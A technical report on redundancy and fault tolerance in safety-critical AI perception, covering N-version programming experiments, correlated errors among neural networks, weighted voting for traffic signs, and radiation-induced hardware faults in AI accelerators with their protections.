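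In June 2025 the SAFEXPLAIN project presented a small demonstrator with exchangeable parts for the network, its supervision and its diagnostics. According to insideHPC's *BSC’s SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025), the AI influences the system's decisions but does not make them alone. HiPEAC's announcement of the presentation, *Making certifiable AI a reality for critical systems* (2025), called its three cases "toy examples".

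Larger demonstrators followed in September. SAFEXPLAIN's *DS3.1 Automotive Safety Demonstration* (2025) describes the car version, which drives in the CARLA simulator. A neural network detects lanes and objects, a rule-based component decides when to brake, and a supervisor monitors perception quality. For the railway, AI-on-Demand Platform's *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023) had announced a system to detect people and obstacles on the track and near the train doors. The system was meant to check whether a safety pattern was viable for driverless operation.

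The space version simulated one satellite approaching another. *SAFEXPLAIN*, by AIKO, the company that built the system, reports that the diagnostics detected every anomaly in a live demonstration with sensor noise, delayed images and deliberate disturbances of the model. This shows that the parts work together and that the system reacts to the faults its builders chose to inject. But AIKO gives no rate of false alarms, and noise and delay are faults that engineers expect. A posture that nobody thought of would be missing from both the training data and the list of injected faults.

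Trials on real vehicles use the obstacles and hardware that a simulator only imitates. Europe's Rail's *D38.4* (2026) reports that a train completed a full day of unattended operation on a test route. It recognised buffer stops and other trains, and consistently stopped at least 15 metres away from them. Stopping was a safe reaction there, and the brakes, sensors and software evidently worked together. But buffer stops and trains are large and stand in expected places, so the trial is weak evidence about how the train would respond to a person crouching on an open line. Any such trial also includes few encounters. Even if a train stopped correctly for 30 people chosen at random from those it would meet in service, the result would show with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than about one in ten.

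## Experiments on whether different networks fail together

Since the 1980s, researchers have measured how often separately developed versions of the same software fail on the same input, first with ordinary programs and later with neural networks. The versions nearly always failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The rate of shared failures ranged from less than twice to about forty times the rate expected under independence, depending mostly on how the versions differed.

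### Twenty-seven programs for one missile problem

*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that the independence that makes redundant hardware reliable cannot be assumed in software. In the best-known test of this assumption, Knight and Leveson's 1986 *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile.

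The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Each program got a different set of tests, so that testing would not remove the same mistakes from all of them. The researchers then ran every program on one million random inputs and compared its 241 results per input with those of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests.

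Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times, given their individual failure rates. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed together.

Some pairs were much worse than that average. Version 8, from the University of Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from the University of California at Irvine, failed on 936. If their failures had been independent, they would have shared about 0.3 on average. In fact, version 20 failed on all 323 inputs where version 8 failed, so using it as a backup would not have prevented any of version 8's failures.

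Voting still helped on average. A single version failed on about 0.07% of inputs, and a vote among three failed on about 0.004%, roughly a 17-fold improvement. If the versions had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. To check whether three points lay on a straight line, for example, several students tested whether the angle between them was zero and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. But a shared mistake doesn't always cause shared failures. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. This mistake made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made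 more than one fail on the same input only eight times.

### The critics and the reply

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, whose group at UCLA had developed the method of voting among separately written programs, and from his former students. They argued that the student programmers had followed a casual process with too little testing, and that a stricter one would have removed most of the faults. In a UCLA study of six programs in six languages, the developers removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

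Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs were more reliable than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also pointed out that the UCLA study counted identical faults but did not test whether failures coincided. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, as often happened in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

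Their best answer to the complaint about process is a later experiment that NASA led at four universities. It produced 20 programs by a method closely related to UCLA's and ran them on 921,000 inputs. The group that analysed the results, which included John Kelly, one of the critics, also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently.

Critics also objected that Knight and Leveson, like Eckhardt and Lee before them, counted a vote as failed whenever most of its versions failed, even if their wrong answers differed. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has failed too. The objection is reasonable for a train that can stop safely when the vote gives no answer, but it matters less for obstacle detection, because two networks that miss the same person give the same wrong answer.

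The experiment still has two weaknesses. Most of the students had worked as programmers for less than a year, and their programs were short, between 327 and 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson noted that the program by their most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others, and they limited their conclusion to the problem they had tested. Michael Lyu, another of the critics, later studied coincident failures himself. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, which he wrote with Cai and Vouk, still described the correlation of faults as a debatable topic.

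Cost long discouraged further experiments on N-version programming, since writing N programs costs about N times as much as writing one. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), AI-written programs have now revived such experiments. This obstacle never applied to neural networks, because anyone can make another version by rerunning the training.

### Early votes among retrained networks

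Proenza, González and Arguimbau (2019), in *First exploration of the potential of diverse training and voting*, trained one small network design from a Google tutorial several times on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. The trained versions differed in the order of the training images and, in some runs, in which images they received. Two voting rules combined the networks' outputs. One took the majority of the chosen digits, and the other added up the probabilities that the networks gave to each digit.

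When three networks were each trained on all 60,000 training images, a single network misread 74 of the 10,000 test images on average. The majority vote was wrong or undecided on 66, and adding the networks' probabilities gave 64 errors. If the networks had failed independently, the majority vote would have failed on about two images, so the actual number was roughly forty times as high.

Three networks, each trained on a different third of the training images, made about 100 errors when the researchers added their probabilities. A single network trained on the whole set made fewer. Proenza and colleagues warned that voting did not guarantee a better result than the best single training run. They suggested it as a way to do better than the average run without knowing in advance which run would be best.

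In the 2020 digit experiment, the errors of two networks with different designs overlapped less, but the networks still gave the same wrong digit at least 27 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

### The Wuppertal experiments

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) estimates that, under favourable assumptions, directly proving that an automated car drives more safely than a person would require at least 1.5 trillion labelled images. If the car had two independent networks and needed only one of them to be right, the same assumptions would reduce this to about 52 million.

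They measured dependence by the correlation between the networks' errors, counting each answer as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. For two networks with the same small error rate p and an error correlation ρ,

P(both wrong) ≈ ρp + p²

When one network is wrong, the other is therefore also wrong with a probability of about ρ + p, where p is the small probability that would apply if the networks failed independently. A pair can be at most 1/ρ times as reliable as a single network, however good the networks are. Even a very low correlation of 0.01 limits the improvement to a factor of 100 and raises the number of images needed from 52 million to about 37 billion.

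Gottschalk and colleagues were prompted by road perception, but their experiments used handwritten letters (EMNIST) and tiny colour photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). They trained pairs of networks that differed in training images, architecture, the rule for choosing starting weights, or all three. The table gives the measured correlations. The rates at which both networks were wrong can be calculated from these correlations and the networks' average accuracy.

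| Difference between the two networks | Correlation, letters | Both wrong, letters | Correlation, photographs | Both wrong, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation in training only | 0.71 | 6.5% | 0.73 | 22% |
| Architecture (one extra layer) | 0.71 | 6.5% | 0.74 | 23% |
| Separate training images | 0.58 | 6.5% | 0.66 | 26% |
| Training images, architecture and rule for starting weights | 0.58 | 6.5% | 0.65 | 26% |

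If their errors had been independent, both networks would have been wrong together on about 1% of letters and 8% to 11% of photographs. Only training the networks on separate images noticeably lowered the correlation between their errors, but these networks were also less accurate. The two effects cancelled out on letters, but on photographs both networks were wrong together more often than before, so choosing the pair with the lowest correlation would have reduced reliability there.

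The researchers also sorted the test images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the two networks were. In the most uncertain group, the correlation was between 0.23 and 0.45. In the most confident group, it was close to 1, so when one network was confidently wrong, the other almost always was too. Some of these cases may be mislabelled images or ambiguous letters, since a handwritten "l" can look just like an "i". Still, the result is discouraging for any voter that treats high confidence as a sign that the networks are right.

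Next, they tried to train networks to make different mistakes by penalising each one for giving a high probability to the other's wrong answers. A mild penalty reduced the correlation on letters to about 0.5, and the pair's combined accuracy rose by almost one percentage point from 93.5%. A severe penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from over 91% to about 72%. Another penalty made the correlation negative but improved the combined result less.

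Using five networks to read the same letters worked little better than using one. Each network was right about 91% of the time, and at least three of the five were right on 92% of letters. If their errors had been independent, at least three would have been right on 99.4%. The article gives this prediction as 96%, but its own formula yields over 99% for networks this accurate. On about 4% of the letters, all five networks were wrong.

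Giving the networks different views helped much more. Gottschalk and colleagues used five networks to classify three-dimensional digits, with each network trained on images from a different angle. The average correlation fell to 0.24. Individually, the networks classified 70% to 82% of digits correctly, and adding their probabilities raised this to 89%. This more than halved the average error rate, although some of the gain must come from the extra information in five views, which a single network could also have used. The researchers estimated that even the lowest correlation they found would reduce the test data needed by at most a factor of ten. They cautioned that their results do not directly apply to sensors as different as cameras, lidar and radar.

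### Traffic signs and weighted votes

Some mistakes are more dangerous than others. A car that mistakes a school crossing for a pedestrian crossing will probably still behave correctly, but one that reads a 20 km/h limit as 70 may not. In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) designed a voting method that accounts for how dangerous each mistake is.

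Researchers trained three different networks, AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, on the same photographs of German traffic signs. They gave every possible confusion between two signs a severity score of 0 if it was harmless, 1 if minor and 10 if dangerous. A network's risk is its average score per image. For example, a network that made 10 dangerous and 50 minor errors on 5,000 images would have a risk of (10 × 10 + 50 × 1)/5,000, or 0.03.

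Each network's weight in the vote is inversely proportional to its risk. The researchers measured the risks on half of the 12,630 test images, which gave weights of 0.573 for EfficientNetB0, 0.301 for VGG16 and 0.126 for AlexNet. To classify an image, the voter multiplies each network's probabilities by that network's weight, adds the results for each type of sign and chooses the type with the highest total.

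Suppose a sign shows a limit of 20, and the networks assign probability only to 20 and 70. AlexNet gives 70 a probability of 0.9, VGG16 gives it 0.6 and EfficientNetB0 gives it 0.2. A majority vote would choose 70. The weighted total for 70 is 0.126 × 0.9 + 0.301 × 0.6 + 0.573 × 0.2, or 0.41, which leaves 0.59 for 20, so the weighted vote correctly chooses 20.

The results on the other half of the test images were as follows.

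| System | Correct | Dangerous errors | Minor errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet alone | 94.17% | 45 | 155 |
| VGG16 alone | 97.37% | 20 | 62 |
| EfficientNetB0 alone | 98.13% | 17 | 27 |
| Majority vote | 97.88% | 17 | 56 |
| Sum of probabilities, equal weights | 98.32% | 14 | 47 |
| Sum of probabilities, safety weights | 98.40% | 11 | 24 |

The majority vote did worse than EfficientNetB0 alone. It made about 134 errors, whereas about 19 would be expected if the networks failed independently. The comparison is slightly unfair to majority voting, because when all three networks disagreed, Gao and colleagues used the answer from AlexNet, the weakest of them.

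The safety weights reduced the dangerous errors from 17 to 11, but a difference of six images out of 6,315 could easily be chance. In another experiment, which divided the test images differently, EfficientNetB0 alone made 16 dangerous errors and the weighted vote made 14, while minor errors rose from 25 to 28. The method may well help a little, but this evidence is too limited to show how much.

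Gao and colleagues also tested a weighted vote that counts only each network's predicted sign and ignores its probabilities. EfficientNetB0 held more than half of the total weight, so the other two networks could never outvote it. In the second division of the images, the vote's results are identical to those of EfficientNetB0 alone. The team also had GPT-4o, a language model, set the weights. These weights gave the highest accuracy in the first division, 98.50%, but 13 dangerous errors.

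The experiments also included adversarial images, in which an attacker changes the pixels slightly to mislead a network. A simple one-step attack did little damage to the weighted vote or the best single network. A stronger attack, which adjusts the pixels over ten steps, reduced the accuracy of EfficientNetB0 from 98% to 55%, with 118 dangerous errors. The weighted vote's accuracy fell to 62%, with 48 dangerous errors. The majority vote had nearly the same accuracy as the weighted vote but made 338 dangerous errors.

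The reduction from 118 to 48 dangerous errors is large enough to take seriously, and the weighted vote also made fewer on a set of Arabic traffic signs, 15 compared with 40. The article mostly compares the vote with AlexNet, which made 539 dangerous errors on the German signs, and this comparison exaggerates the benefit. A system that misreads more than a third of its signs under attack is not safe, even if most of the errors are minor. An attacker who knew the voting rule could target the weighted total, so these figures are not a worst case.

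### Several detectors in one simulated street

An image of a real street usually contains several objects, and a detector can find some and miss others. Nagao and Machida (2026) proposed two metrics for this case in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*. For each image, they list every real object and every false alarm from any detector. They count a detector as wrong on the objects it misses and on its own false alarms.

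- Coverage (Cov_OD) is 1 minus the share of the list that all detectors get wrong, averaged over the images.
- Certainty (Cer_OD) is 1 minus the share that at least one detector gets wrong, averaged in the same way.

In their example, an image contains a person, a bike and a dog. Both detectors find the person, only one finds the bike, and neither finds the dog. Coverage is therefore 2/3 and certainty is 1/3. Older metrics that score whole images would give 0 for both, because neither detector found all three objects.

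Nagao and Machida treat certainty and coverage as lower and upper limits on what any voting rule can achieve, but coverage can set the upper limit too high. Suppose the detector that missed the bike also reports a pedestrian who is not there. The list now has four entries, and the dog is still the only one that both detectors get wrong, so coverage rises from 2/3 to 3/4 although the detector has got worse. The bike and the imaginary pedestrian each have one vote, so a rule that only counts votes cannot keep one and discard the other.

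They tested the metrics on 2,000 images per camera from the CARLA driving simulator, using either one detector with up to five cameras or up to five detectors with one camera. The cameras sat side by side, at most 60 centimetres from the car's centre line. They started with a single detector, YOLOv8n, which had a coverage of 0.806.

| Number of versions | Coverage, more cameras | Certainty, more cameras | Coverage, more detectors | Certainty, more detectors |
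|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.806 |
| 2 | 0.845 | 0.767 | 0.904 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.867 | 0.739 | 0.932 | 0.700 |
| 5 | 0.903 | 0.687 | 0.956 | 0.628 |

Two different detectors covered as much as one detector with five cameras. The comparison puts the five-camera setup at a disadvantage, because the researchers judged every view against the objects visible from the centre, and objects appear in slightly different places from the side.

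Nagao and Machida then tested all 21 pairs and 35 triples of seven detectors. Combinations of different architectures had higher coverage, while combinations of similar ones had higher certainty. YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, from the same family, were both wrong on 14.5% of the entries, compared with 7.1% for FCOS and SSD. If the detectors' errors were independent, the figure would be less than 4% for either pair.

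The results also give a little evidence on whether networks fail together more often when they share a backbone, the part of a network that extracts general features from the image. RetinaNet and FCOS both used a ResNet-50 backbone and were both wrong on 8.7% of the entries, three times the rate expected if their errors were independent. RetinaNet and YOLOv8n, which had different backbones, were both wrong on 10.0%, or 3.5 times the expected rate. Sharing a backbone design did not make the overlap noticeably worse here. Sharing could still matter when two teams start from the same pretrained weights, since both networks would then inherit any gaps in the original training images.

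The article recommends that designers calculate both metrics before choosing a voting rule. High coverage favours accepting an object that any one detector or a majority reports, while high certainty favours requiring all three to agree. Across the 35 triples, coverage correlated with final accuracy at 0.72 under the "any one" rule and 0.61 under majority voting, and certainty correlated with accuracy at 0.47 when all three had to agree. The triples are all drawn from the same seven detectors, so they amount to far fewer than 35 independent observations.

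The article also recommends choosing a third detector that has low certainty when paired with each of the existing two. For FCOS and SSD, this rule selects RT-DETR, which raised coverage from 0.929 to 0.947, compared with 0.941 for YOLOv11n. The gain is small, and the rule could select a bad detector, because a bad detector also has low certainty with every partner.

High coverage did not guarantee a good result either. The researchers measured final accuracy by mean average precision, a standard score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding objects without false alarms. The triple with the highest coverage, RT-DETR, FCOS and SSD, scored at most 0.557 under the three voting rules, while RetinaNet alone scored 0.588. Four detectors reached 0.609 when at least two had to agree. When the researchers added SSD, the weakest detector, and required three of the five to agree, the score dropped to 0.559.

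### Which differences reduce shared errors

The experiments use different measures, but most of their results can be converted into the probability that one version is wrong when the other is. The table gives this probability, calculated from the published results assuming that both versions are equally accurate.

| Difference between the two versions | Task | Chance that the other is wrong too | The same chance if independent |
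|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation in training only | Letters | 74% | 9% |
| One extra layer | Letters | 74% | 9% |
| Separate training images | Letters | 62% | 10% |
| Camera 30 cm to the side | Simulated street | 80% | 19% |
| Detectors of one family (YOLOv8n, YOLOv11n) | Simulated street | 77% | 19% |
| Detectors of different families (YOLOv8n, RT-DETR) | Simulated street | 52% | 19% |
| Detectors of different families (FCOS, SSD) | Simulated street | 36% | 20% |
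| Viewing angle | 3D digits | 43% | 25% |

Retraining the same design is the easiest way to get diverse networks, but it seems to help the least. Using different architectures helps if they differ substantially, as FCOS and SSD do, but adding a layer to a small network changes almost nothing. The figures for the simulated street probably understate how often detectors miss the same objects, because they also include false alarms, which detectors share less often.

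Moving the camera by 30 centimetres barely changes the network's input, and altering a copy of the image, for example by shifting it a few pixels, probably changes the input about as little.

A large change in viewpoint helped much more, which is some reason to expect that a camera and a lidar would share fewer errors than two cameras. But none of these experiments tested such a pair, and results from a digit viewed from five angles can't show how much the two sensors' errors overlap in conditions such as heavy rain or snow.

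### How far benchmark results reach

Benchmarks are good for comparing designs because researchers can run all versions on the same images and see which ones fail together. They can reject a poor pair after a few thousand images. Nagao and Machida needed only 2,000 to show that the errors of two YOLO detectors overlap far more than those of FCOS and SSD. Such tests can also disprove that versions fail independently, because shared errors soon appear when each version is wrong on several percent of the images.

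Showing that joint failures are very rare is much harder. Even if the weighted vote on traffic signs had made no errors on its 6,315 test images, the test would have shown with 95% confidence only that the vote misreads fewer than about one sign in 2,100. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at the failure rates life-critical systems need.

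In the experiments on letters, digits and signs, the test images came from the same collections as the training images. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often networks would fail together in thick fog, at night or in front of an object that none of them had seen in training. Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty model suggests that networks would fail together more often in these cases, because the image would be hard for every camera network at once.

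Even the largest of these experiments falls far short of the certification targets. Knight and Leveson estimated that their million inputs represented about twenty years of service, assuming one unusual radar event every ten minutes. The six programs that never failed therefore had, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. This upper bound is about 18,000 times the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

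## Hardware faults in AI accelerators

In the experiments on shared errors, the chips were assumed to do the arithmetic correctly, but chips occasionally make errors. A neutron from cosmic radiation can flip a bit in memory or in a computing circuit, and a worn circuit can produce the same wrong bit for as long as it stays in service. Most of these faults have no effect on the output, and some crash the computer, which a watchdog timer can detect. Silent data corruption is harder to deal with, because the computation finishes normally and returns a wrong result without an error signal.

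### From a flipped bit to a missed person

An accelerator is a chip, or part of one, built for the multiplications and additions in neural networks. Many contain a systolic array, a grid of small units that each multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical one. Each unit holds one weight, an 8-bit whole number. The layer's inputs, also 8-bit, move through the grid from left to right, and the running totals move from top to bottom. An accumulator below each column adds these totals until the sum for one output is complete.

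The sums need 32 bits because they can grow far beyond the 8-bit range. A rounding stage then drops the lowest bits and limits the result to between −128 and 127. Buffers hold the weights and inputs, and control logic counts through the loops, calculates memory addresses and starts and stops the array.

Suppose the rounding stage drops eight bits, which divides the sum by 256, so that a correct sum of 5,120 becomes 20. If a fault flips the accumulator bit worth 8, the sum becomes 5,128, which still becomes 20 after rounding, so the error disappears. If the fault flips the bit worth 1,048,576, the result exceeds the 8-bit range and is capped at 127. If a high value here counts in the next layer as evidence that no person is present, the detector's confidence that someone is there may fall below its threshold, and the detector would then report a clear track.

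Jonckers and colleagues simulated such bit flips in three small image classifiers. A flip in an accumulator changed the answer in up to 25% of runs for one digit classifier, 2.5% for another and 30% for a classifier of small photographs. Flips in the 8-bit registers hardly ever changed the answer. The ranking of the registers by sensitivity probably carries over to large detectors better than the percentages do.

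Faults in the control logic don't produce odd-looking numbers. Suppose a layer adds up 64 input channels in two blocks of 32, and a flipped bit in a loop counter makes the controller stop after the first block. Every output in that part of the image then lacks half its terms, and the network's confidence that it has detected a person might drop from 0.8 to 0.3. Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-NEureka*, simulated controller faults in an accelerator and found that most of those with a visible effect produced wrong results. Few made the chip hang, because the faults typically caused it to skip work.

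### Why the exponent matters most

Many networks run on graphics processors (GPUs) with floating-point numbers, whose bits differ even more in importance. The common 32-bit format has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits, which together represent the value ±1.fraction × 2^(exponent − 127). A weight of 0.05 is 1.6 × 2⁻⁵, so its stored exponent is 122, or 01111010 in binary. Flipping one bit of this weight has the following effects.

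| Flipped bit | Weight after the flip |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.049999997 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.034 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.1 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 3 × 10⁻²¹, effectively zero |
| Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁷ |

Trained weights are mostly small, so their highest exponent bit is nearly always 0. Flipping it makes the weight enormous, and the error then spreads through all later layers. Setting a single weight to zero usually does little harm, because each output adds up many products.

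*Hardware faults that matter* (Qutub, Geissler and colleagues, 2022) confirmed this pattern in three object detectors. Almost all the weight faults that produced large values and corrupted images were flips of the highest exponent bit, and flips in fraction bits had no relevant effect. A random flip in a weight silently corrupted between 1.5% and 4.2% of images, which fits with one bit in 32, or about 3%, being dangerous.

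### Injecting faults and shooting particles

In simulated fault injection, experimenters run the network without a fault and keep its output as a reference. They then rerun it on the same image, flip a random bit at a random moment during the run, and compare the outputs. Thousands of repetitions give the probability that a fault is harmful once it has occurred, but not how often faults occur.

Flipping bits in software is a fast way to simulate faults, but testing every bit is still impractical because a 16-bit network with 10 million weights has 160 million bits (*Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models*, 2023). Simulating the circuit can also test faults in the control logic, but takes far longer. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate of 480,000 hours for one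 experiment on matrix multiplication.

The alternative to simulating faults is to put a real chip in a particle beam while it processes images. The particles also hit circuits that simulators can't reach, but experimenters see only the final output. The ChipIR facility in Britain delivers about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre each second, compared with 13 an hour naturally at sea level. *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU* (Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues, 2025) calculates that one minute in the beam equals 1,844 years of natural exposure. The paper equates its 266 hours of testing with 258 billion years, but its own figures yield 258 billion hours, or about 29 million years.

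To get a failure rate, experimenters divide the number of errors by the number of neutrons per square centimetre and multiply by the natural flux, as in *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* (2020). Suppose a chip makes 20 critical errors in eight hours at ChipIR, during which about 10¹¹ neutrons hit each square centimetre. With a natural flux of 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour, the rate is 20/10¹¹ × 13 = 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or 2.6 FIT (failures per billion hours). With only 20 errors, the 95% confidence interval is about 1.6 to 4 FIT.

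Experimenters also have to decide which errors count. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues call a silent error critical if it changes any detected object or its class, and tolerable if it changes only the output numbers. Qutub and colleagues count an image as corrupted if a fault changes the number of missed or falsely detected objects.

### How detectors respond

In the neutron tests by Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues, 21% of the silent errors in the detector YOLOv3 were critical with 16-bit numbers and 27% with 32-bit numbers. Crashes were more common than silent errors in every configuration. The researchers published only relative rates, to protect commercially sensitive data, so these rates can't be compared with a certification target.

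*Assessment of radiation induced soft error* (2024) gives absolute rates for an obstacle detector on unmanned boats. Neutrons caused 77 silent failures, including missed objects and detections of objects that did not exist. The better of two software configurations had a rate of 34.3 FIT at sea level and 308.6 FIT at Lake Titicaca, high in the Andes, where the atmosphere blocks fewer neutrons. The sea-level rate, 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, is below the freight train's limit of 10⁻⁷ but more than three times the ASIL D target and 34 times the aviation limit. The rate in aircraft should be higher, because they fly well above the altitude of Lake Titicaca.

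In the corrupted images from simulations by Qutub and colleagues, YOLOv3 on average lost between a fifth and almost half of the objects it had detected without the fault, and added dozens or hundreds of false ones. Faster R-CNN added none, but lost 10% to 33% of the real objects. Faster R-CNN's behaviour would be worse for the freight train, because YOLOv3's hundreds of false obstacles would at least stop the train.

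The usual accuracy score, average precision, can hide the damage from hardware faults. When Qutub and colleagues flipped bits in Faster R-CNN's intermediate results on road scenes, the score changed by less than 0.1%. But the flips silently corrupted the output for 0.7% of the images, which lost a third of their correct detections on average.

A fault can also corrupt many answers in a row. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (Memon, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which an accelerator repeatedly classified ten photographs while exposed to a proton beam. In one block of 100 classifications, it gave 61 correct answers and then answered "bird" 39 times in a row, although none of the photographs showed a bird. The program kept running and produced an answer every 23 or 24 milliseconds, and the system log and sampled power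 readings looked normal. A memory test found no errors, but it covered only 0.5% of the memory. The wrong answers stopped when the test procedure reloaded the chip's configuration, as it did after every block.

A train at 120 km/h would travel 30 metres during those 39 wrong answers, and a majority vote over successive images would also have been wrong. A watchdog checks only that answers arrive, so it would have missed these errors, but it could have detected the seven interruptions that Memon and colleagues also recorded. The researchers could not identify the source of the faults. All the events occurred when the beam also covered the external memory, but those runs came later, after the board had absorbed more radiation.

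### Where simulation and beam tests disagree

A single particle often corrupts many results. GPUs run threads in groups of 32, and one fault in the scheduler can affect the whole group. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues compared a single-bit simulation of faults in YOLOv3 with one that included these group faults. The single-bit simulation understated the share of critical errors by a factor of 3.5 with 16-bit numbers and 8.7 with 32-bit numbers because it left out group faults.

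The fuller simulation came close to the beam results, but the researchers ran it only on images that had already produced critical errors in the beam, which may partly explain the agreement.

Measured failure rates depend on the choice of test images. Ahmadilivani, Cherezova and colleagues (2026) report in *Reliability Assessment of Deep Neural Networks and Accelerators Across Design Stages* that selecting images by the network's confidence changed measured failure rates by up to ten times, both in simulation and in a neutron beam. A small random sample can substantially understate the rate. A small numerical error can change the network's answer when the network is only just confident enough, as is likely with a distant person.

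Short beam tests can also miss rare events. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) describes tests of a spiking network, which communicates by pulses. The network's accuracy stayed stable in runs of about 20 minutes but dropped abruptly in two of six runs of about four hours. The cause may lie outside the memory that the accompanying simulation tested.

### What each protection covers and costs

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each word, for example seven for every 32 bits of data. It can correct one flipped bit in a word and detect two, but it doesn't protect the circuits that do the arithmetic. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) reports a proton test of Google's TPU accelerator in which the main type of error was silent corruption from the logic and on-chip memory, often with no warning from the error-correction system.

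The errors that error-correcting memory removes are often harmless. When Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues switched it on for an older detector, YOLOv1, the share of silent errors that were critical rose from 8% to 61%, because tolerable errors became much rarer and critical ones did not. Crashes increased by up to 30% across the networks, because the memory stops the program when it finds a double bit flip. Trading silent errors for crashes is reasonable on a train that brakes when results stop arriving.

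Checksums can detect errors in matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a network's computation. Suppose the chip multiplies the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the one with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), so its columns add up to 62 and 72. The chip can also calculate these totals by adding up the columns of the first matrix to get (4, 6) and multiplying this by the second matrix. If a flipped bit turns 43 into 171, the first column of the product adds up to 190, which doesn't match the 62 from the second calculation.

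For matrices of 256 by 256, this check adds only about 1% to the arithmetic. A similar check on the rows can locate a single wrong number so that the chip can correct it. But the check misses a weight that was already wrong before the multiplication, because both calculations use it and the totals agree. Floating-point results also need a tolerance for rounding, which can hide small errors.

*Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) proposes limiting intermediate results to the range seen in normal operation, which also adds little computation. This would stop the effects of a weight of 1.7 × 10³⁷ from spreading, but it would not detect the skipped channels in the earlier example, because the resulting sums are within the normal range.

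The table compares the main options. Its measured overheads for triple computation, selective duplication and self-testing come from a survey by Tedeschi and colleagues. They apply to different chips, so they indicate only the rough scale.

| Protection | What it covers | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | Single flips in stored data; detects double flips | Arithmetic and control logic | 22% more storage with seven check bits per 32 |
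| Checksums | Errors in matrix products | Weights that were already wrong; other operations | About 1% more arithmetic for large matrices |
| Lockstep or duplicate computation | Any fault that makes the copies differ | Faults that affect both copies alike | About twice the hardware or time |
| Triple computation | The same faults, and corrects them by majority | Faults shared by two copies; voter faults | About three times the hardware; in one design, three times the energy |
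| Selective duplication | Faults in chosen control circuits and outputs | Everything left unduplicated | In one design, 31% more area, 33% more energy and 11% more time |
| Periodic self-test | Lasting faults | Brief faults, and lasting ones until the next test | In one design, up to 17% more logic and no extra time |

Selective duplication depends on knowing which parts of the network most need protection. In neutron tests of a vision transformer by Coelho and colleagues, the main processing layers had the highest overall error rate, but errors in the first stage, which converts pieces of the image into numbers, were more likely to change the answer. Duplicating only the layers with the most errors would therefore have left the first stage unprotected.

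### Two copies on one chip

Two copies of a computation on one chip usually share a clock and a power supply, and often a scheduler. A faulty scheduler could make both copies skip the same block of work, and comparing their results would miss the error because both would be wrong in the same way. A complete clock or power failure is easier to handle because it stops both copies, which a watchdog outside the chip can detect.

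Running redundant copies of a computation at staggered times, as lockstep processors do, helps protect against brief clock or power disturbances. Protecting against a permanent fault also requires running the copies on different hardware units, because a broken multiplier would produce the same error in both.

On a GPU, programmers can start the second copy of a computation after a delay and try to run it on different processing blocks from the first. The hardware scheduler normally assigns work to blocks, so programmers must check that the copies use different ones. Both copies may still depend on the same scheduler and memory.

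The Barcelona researchers also make identical errors less likely by running the network on shifted or mirrored copies of an image. But even correct results then differ slightly between runs, so a small hardware error can be mistaken for a normal difference.

### Safe-NEureka and ZuSE-KI-mobil

Tedeschi and colleagues designed Safe-NEureka for satellites, which face much more radiation than cars or trains and have little power to spare. Its array has two halves. In performance mode, each half processes a different part of the image. In redundancy mode, both process the same part, one clock cycle apart, and the chip compares the results before writing them to memory. If the results differ, the chip repeats that part of the calculation, which takes 150 clock cycles, or 0.3 microseconds, for a simple layer with 64 input channels.

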